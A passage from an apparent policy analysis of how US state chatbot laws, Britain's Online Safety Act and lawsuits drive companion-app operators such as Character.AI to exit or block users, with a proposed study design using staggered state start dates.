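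The YouTube case has one close parallel, the default limits that Adam's Law sets on notifications and memory for children. A companion app that keeps no memory of its users from one day to the next will retain fewer of them, and this loss grows with the number of children who use the app. The loss is separate from the fixed cost of paperwork, which is the startup groups' main complaint.

In all three cases, a single authority or platform could enforce the rules against almost everyone. Google, for example, can remove any game from its store. Colorado, by contrast, expects to enforce its chatbot act without hiring anyone, and operators who doubt that anyone will check may stay in the market without complying.

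### Services that closed or blocked users

Some services have reacted to online safety laws by shutting down. In December 2024 the volunteer who ran LFGSS, a London cycling forum, announced plans to close it along with about 300 other small forums on the same software. The volunteer cited the risk of personal liability and planned the closures for March 2025, just before the first duties under Britain's Online Safety Act began. A forum for hamster owners announced its closure around the same time.

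Mississippi requires social media services to verify every user's age and obtain a parent's consent for minors. In August 2025 the social network Bluesky blocked users in the state, explaining that its small team could not justify the work. Dreamwidth, a small blogging site, also announced a block. Bluesky had introduced age checks in Britain weeks earlier. Britain has more than twenty times as many people as Mississippi, which could explain why Bluesky considered compliance worthwhile there but not in Mississippi.

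None of these operators waited for a fine, and the largest possible penalty seems to have worried them more than the likely one. But these cases are public because the operators announced them, so they leave out forum owners who read the rules and carried on. An announced closure may also be averted if another volunteer takes over, or reversed later. None of these services offered companion chatbots, the stated target of the newer laws.

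### Character.AI's ban on minors and its bankruptcy

Character.AI is the most prominent company to give up young users. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18, and it did so by late November. No American law required this. California's SB 243, which the governor had just signed, lets minors keep chatting. Megan Garcia and other families were suing the company, and lawmakers were threatening bans. The lawsuits are a more likely cause than SB 243, but the company faced all of these pressures at once.

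On 12 October 2026 Character.ai filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a firm keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) emphasised the lawsuits.

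The accounts point more to the cost of running the product. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million in a month. From January to August 2026, computing cost $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month. Even the company's highest monthly revenue would have covered only about three-quarters of that, and it also had employees and lawyers to pay.

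Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that Character.ai told the court that legal costs had contributed to its bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable even without them. Its competitors could also afford losses that it could not, because Google and Meta can pay for chatbots out of advertising revenue and OpenAI has repeatedly raised new money.

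Character.AI had tried to save money by fine-tuning open-weight models instead of training its own. A firm like Leo's fine-tunes open-weight models from the start and never pays to train a base model, so Character.AI's losses are a poor guide to such a firm's prospects.

Character.AI's service is to keep running despite the bankruptcy. In December 2026 a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. The accounts and data of users under 18 will not pass to the buyer. Disney has separately agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property. The two deals total about $52 million, for a company that investors valued at $1 billion in 2023. A loss on that scale could deter investors from companion apps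 regardless of what the states do.

### Telling laws from lawsuits and competition

The different pressures should leave different traces, which a researcher can look for.

| Cause | When exits should rise | Which apps should leave |
|---|---|---|
| A state chatbot law | Around its signing or its start date | Companion apps open to minors in that state |
| Lawsuits | After a family sues, or after a ruling or settlement | Mostly companies that could pay damages |
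| Running costs and competition | Gradually, or after a rival launches a similar product | All companion apps, including those for adults only |
| An app store's own rules | On the date the store sets | Apps in that store, but not websites |

Character.AI's bankruptcy fits the third row best, and its ban on minors fits the second. The British closures clearly fit the first.

The effects of laws and lawsuits are hard to separate completely, because some laws let people sue. SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation claim at least $1,000, so a firm that leaves California for fear of being sued is responding to both. Nebraska's law is a useful contrast because only the Attorney General can enforce it. If two similar laws differed mainly in who could sue, and far more operators left the state where families could, fear of private suits would be the likely reason.

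### Entry that continued, and exits that lawmakers want

There is also evidence that new operators, such as Seewa AI and HereHaven, keep entering the market. HereHaven's founder hoped to gain from Character.AI's ban on minors. Three of the four companion services that Australia's regulator pressed stayed in the country. These examples are as selective as those of closures, but they show that pressure on a large company can lead small ones to enter.

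Lawmakers also intend some exits. An app that closes because it can't stop its characters from flirting with thirteen-year-olds would be a success by the reasoning behind AB 1064, the California bill that the governor vetoed.

The GDPR study offers some evidence that the right products leave. Among apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location, 29.7% disappeared within a quarter of the law taking effect, compared with 15.6% of the others. A third of apps vanished around that time, but they accounted for only about 3% of use. If chatbot laws worked the same way, they would mostly remove little-used apps with poor safeguards.

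But the outcome could be worse, because a law tends to drive out the people who take it seriously. A careful two-person firm may read Adam's Law, work out what the risk assessment would cost and give up, while an anonymous site that has never heard of the law carries on. The cycling forum's owner had clearly read the rules. If careful operators leave first, the average companion app that a child can find might become more dangerous even as the number of apps falls. No study has tested this for chatbots. Testing it would require recording how safe each app was before it left the market and where its young users went next.

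### A study that uses the states' start dates

Because the state laws start on different dates, they allow a better test than comparing the whole country before and after. At each date, a researcher could compare states where a law has just taken effect with states where none has, using the same subtraction as the study of children's games.

The most useful outcome to measure is whether a child can start a conversation with a companion app. Each month, researchers would try every app on a list through an internet connection in each state, once posing as a 15-year-old and once as an adult. This would detect apps that block a single state or ban minors, which a count of apps would miss.

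- **When to begin.** New apps started to decline before the GDPR took effect, and Kircher and Foerderer measured from the announcement of Google's rule for the same reason. Nebraska's governor signed its law in April 2026 and Colorado's followed in May, so the list of apps should come from archived store records older than that.
- **Which apps to compare.** Narrow-topic chatbots, which Nebraska and Colorado exempt, would show how much of any change came from cheaper coding or cheaper models.
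- **Which states to compare.** States whose laws began earlier, such as New York and Hawaii, make poor comparisons for Colorado in January 2027, because operators may still be adjusting to those laws. A common statistical shortcut uses them anyway.
- **What else starts that day.** On 1 January 2027 California brings in both the age rule in Adam's Law and the age signal for apps. One adds a cost and the other reduces it, so the net change in California could be small even if each had a large effect. Colorado has no such signal and gives a cleaner test.

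The bigger difficulty is that Apple and Google let developers choose which countries to release an app in, but not which American states. To block one state, a developer has to build a separate check of where each user is, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the state's size. If all of Leo's users paid $5 a month and were spread across the country in proportion to population, Colorado would bring in about $8,600 a year and California about $55,700. If each state's law cost $16,377 a year to obey, which is the official estimate for California's privacy rules, the firm would lose money by staying in Colorado but not by staying in California. But meeting California's rules would complete much of the work needed for Colorado, so the firm might apply one set of rules everywhere.

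That choice would hide the effect of the law. Suppose 80% of the apps on the list admit a 15-year-old in every state in December 2026, and Colorado's law then cuts the share in Colorado to 50%. Ohio, which has no such law, is the comparison.

| | Colorado | Ohio | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators change the app only in Colorado | Falls from 80% to 50% | Stays at 80% | −30 points |
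| Most operators change the app everywhere | Falls from 80% to 50% | Falls from 80% to 55% | −5 points |

The law affects Coloradans equally in both rows, but the study would find almost no effect in the second. Janßen and colleagues had a similar problem when apps from outside the EU disappeared about as often as European ones.

The problem is worse for entry. A developer who abandons Leo because of the laws in Colorado and California abandons it in Ohio too, so comparing states cannot detect the loss. A researcher could instead compare companion apps with exempt kinds of chatbot nationwide, and survey people who have published companion models about products they decided not to launch, as the GDPR study did. The researcher could also rank existing apps by the share of their users who lived in the covered states before the laws began. An app with a third of its users in California should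 respond more strongly than one with a twentieth.

The monthly checks would also show how much the laws affect apps in other states. If an app starts asking for proof of age in Ohio on the same day as in Colorado, the researcher can count it as a national response and drop Ohio as a comparison for that app.
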